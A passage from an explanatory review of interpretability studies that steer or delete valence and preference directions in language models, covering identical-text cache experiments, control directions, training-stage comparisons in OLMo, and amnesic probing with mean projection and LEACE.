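and calculate it twice for each transcript. The original cache comes from the steered run. For the clean cache, the model reads the finished transcript again without steering. The margin with the clean cache shows what the words alone do, which the researchers call the text channel. The hidden-state channel is the additional effect of the original cache:

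hidden-state effect = m(original cache) − m(clean cache)

Both channels affected choices in OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. More positive steering led to more cheerful descriptions, which by themselves made the model favour that zone. The original cache added to this effect.

In the first version, the steered model still wrote the text, so the hidden effect might have depended on a match between cheerful words and a cheerful state. Berg and Kaiser therefore ran a second version in which the model wrote all twelve descriptions without steering. They steered it only while it reread one zone's descriptions to build the cache. The visible text was identical across conditions, but the margin still rose steadily with steering strength, by about as much as in the first version.

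In one such session, positive steering raised the margin from 1.78 to 3.53. Considering only the two zones, the probability of choosing the steered one rose from about 86% to 97%. The model would have picked this zone anyway, and steering the hidden state made the choice more certain.

For each of seven models, Berg and Kaiser aimed for the strongest push that shifted the text's valence and left the text coherent. The table gives the size of that push as a share of the typical length of an activation vector.

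| Model | Strongest push | Hidden-state effect with identical text |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | 30% | Robust |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30% | Robust |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | Robust |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 70% | Robust |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | Robust |
| Qwen3-32B | 30% | Only when asked which zone to avoid |
| Gemma-3-27B | 15% | Not robust; shrinks at the strongest pushes |

These pushes are much larger than the 6% that Gilg and colleagues used, though weaker pushes also had detectable effects in the three models where Berg and Kaiser tried them. The preference vector controls Gemma-3-27B's task choices well, but that model is one of the two without a robust effect here. It also tended to avoid any zone where the researchers had steered strongly, whatever the direction.

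### Controls for the hidden effect

The controls are better than in most steering studies. Besides random directions, Berg and Kaiser built directions for indoor or outdoor, large or small, and fast or slow, using much the same method as for the valence vector. They checked that steering with these directions usually changed the model's answers about its surroundings as intended. In the five models with a robust effect, all three control directions affected choice less than valence did. Some of them shifted the choice the same way whether the push was positive or negative, which suggests a general aversion to steered zones.

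The effect reversed in every model that had shown it when the researchers asked which zone to avoid instead of which to continue in. A direction that only made one zone stand out would not cause this reversal. The researchers also asked the models to repeat an earlier description word for word, and accuracy hardly fell in most of them, so the injected state doesn't seem to work by corrupting what the model retrieves about the zone. The effect also appeared when the turns contained only the zone's name and an empty reply.

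These controls don't distinguish between a model that likes a zone and one that associates it with pleasant writing. The text has the same tone in every condition, but the vector comes from pleasant and unpleasant passages, so the cache may represent the zone as if the text had described it cheerfully. The experiment rules out the tone of the text as the whole explanation, but not tone represented in the cache.

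### The training stage at which the effect appears

OLMo's developers published versions from several stages of its training, so Berg and Kaiser gave the same transcripts to each version to find when the effect appears. The hidden-state effect was nearly absent in the base model and small after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. It came close to its final size after direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. The valence vectors built separately at each stage were almost identical, with cosines above 0.99. Preference training therefore seems to connect choices to a valence representation that the model already had.

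The effect of the text grew in much the same way. The base model barely responded to cheerful or gloomy descriptions either, so hidden pleasantness may have had no effect on it partly because it generally failed to base its answers on the conversation. Preference training seems to make the model's choices depend more on both written and hidden pleasantness. This fits the worry that developers' training makes a model's preferences and raters' preferences hard to tell apart.

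### When somebody else visits the zone

If the injected state were something like the model's own feeling about its visit, the effect of steering should depend on who made the visit. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the transcripts so that a person called Maya visits the zones, and steered only during the descriptions of the visits. Steering during Maya's visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits did. The ratios of the two effects were 1.08 for OLMo, 1.01 for Qwen2.5 and 0.99 for Llama. Other wordings of the question gave ratios between 0.64 and 1.22, but no model showed a consistently larger effect for its own visits.

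When the model and Maya both visited the zones in the same conversation, the model's own visits counted somewhat more, with ratios of 0.88 for OLMo and 0.80 for Qwen2.5. But steering shifted the model's predictions about Sam, a third person who had visited neither zone, by at least as much as it shifted the model's own choice.

Berg and Kaiser conclude that the state mainly becomes a value of the zone, which anyone choosing can use. By Gilg and colleagues' definition, this looks more like a description ("Zone K7 is nice") than an evaluation from the model's point of view. The result isn't conclusive, because people also come to like places that others have enjoyed, and might expect a stranger to like them too.

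A better test would give Sam unusual tastes, for example by mentioning in the conversation that Sam loves bleak, unsettling places. If negative steering then makes the model avoid a zone but predict that Sam will choose it, the cached state holds something like a description of the zone, which the model combines with each person's tastes. If the model predicts that Sam will avoid the zone too, the cached state acts more like a general negative rating. Neither outcome would suggest a feeling that belongs to the model alone.

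In a separate experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo a tool that could clear an unexplained "adjustment" to its processing. OLMo used it on about 35% of turns under full negative steering, 21% at half strength, 7% under random steering and 4% to 5% under positive steering. When it could give itself positive steering, it rarely did. OLMo could read the text it had written under steering, so although its behaviour resembles escape from a bad state, it may have been a response to that text.

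No one has yet run the identical-text design with a preference vector or with real tasks. Berg and Kaiser suggest extending it to tasks that matter to the model. An experimenter could inject the preference vector while a model reads one of two neutral task descriptions, then ask it to choose between the tasks later. This would test whether the injection leaves the task with a lasting value or only affects the choice while it is active.

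### Deleting a direction

A model may respond to a push along a direction that it doesn't normally rely on. To test for reliance, researchers remove the direction and see whether behaviour changes:

x → x − (ŵᵀx)ŵ

After this step the activations have no component along ŵ, and the probe gives every text the same score.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the approach with Google's BERT. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, while always guessing the more common answer would get 59%. But removing this information from the final layer slightly improved BERT's word predictions, from 94.0% to 94.2%. BERT evidently didn't need the information in that layer, though it may use it in an earlier one. Across six grammatical and semantic properties, a probe's accuracy had almost no relation to how much removing the information harmed BERT's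 predictions.

The removal method matters a lot. Elazar and colleagues removed the directions of one probe after another, as Gilg and colleagues did on Gemma, but continued until no probe worked. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment and compares this method with mean projection, which removes one direction per category, calculated from the difference between that category's average activation and the average for the rest. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which is 94.1% before any removal.

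| Property | Repeated probes | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For grammatical relations, the repeated method removed 779 directions from vectors with only 768 entries, so it can have left little of the original vector. Removing random directions did even more damage in two of the three cases, so we can't conclude anything about grammar from the large drops. With mean projection, removing the property always did more damage than removing random directions. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that imperfect removal confounds causal conclusions.

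Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from every token in Gemma. The model's most common choice stayed the same for 98% to 99% of task pairs, even at layer 23, where steering works best. Removing a random direction had a larger effect, with the choice staying the same for about 75% to 96% of pairs. Bianco and Shiller also found that removal had less effect than steering, as deleting their pleasure direction changed the log odds by only −0.125.

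Random directions had no effect in the steering test but changed up to a quarter of choices when removed, perhaps partly because the two tests count changes differently. The steering test measures whether choices move towards the pushed task, so changes in opposite directions cancel out, while the removal test counts every change. The researchers also removed directions from all tokens, rather than only those of the tasks. And a random direction may have accounted for more of each activation vector than the preference vector did, so removing it would have been a bigger disturbance. A fairer control would use random directions that remove the same amount as the preference vector.

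### Several probes for one preference

Deleting the preference vector leaves plenty of information about utility in Gemma's activations, so its unchanged choices don't show that its preferences have no effect on them. Probes trained after the deletion still predicted utilities well on the original task pool, and Gilg and colleagues claim only that their vector exists, not that it is unique.

Several probes at right angles to each other can even read the same underlying quantity. Suppose two entries of an activation vector are noisy copies of a task's utility u, which has a variance of 1:

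x₁ = u + noise with variance 1

x₂ = u + noise with variance 0.25

The best linear probe gives more weight to the cleaner copy. Its weights are proportional to (1, 4), and it correlates with u at 0.91. After the researcher removes this direction, only the direction (4, −1) remains. The reading along it is

4x₁ − x₂ = 3u + noise

which still correlates with u at about 0.60. There is only one utility here, but two probes at right angles both predict it, and deleting the better one leaves a model with a usable copy.

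A more thorough deletion would remove the direction along which activations vary together with utility, in this case (1, 1). This would leave x₁ − x₂, which contains only noise. In general, once the covariance between activations and utilities is removed, no linear probe can predict the utilities, at least on the data used to calculate the covariance. Mean projection applies a similar idea to categories, and LEACE, the other method that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested, is proven to remove all linear information about the property. A researcher could use LEACE to remove linear information about Gemma's utilities at each layer, then have Gemma make the choices again.

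If the choices changed after the deletion, topic could still be the reason. On the invented pool where the activations encode only whether a task is maths, removing everything that predicts utility would remove the maths feature, and a model that had been choosing by topic could no longer do so. As a control for their own experiments, Elazar and colleagues suggest giving the deleted property back as an explicit label, retraining the later layers to use it, and checking whether performance recovers. A preference researcher could give back only the topic. If the original choices between topics returned but the original choices between tasks on the same topic did not, the deletion had removed something about preference that the topic doesn't contain.
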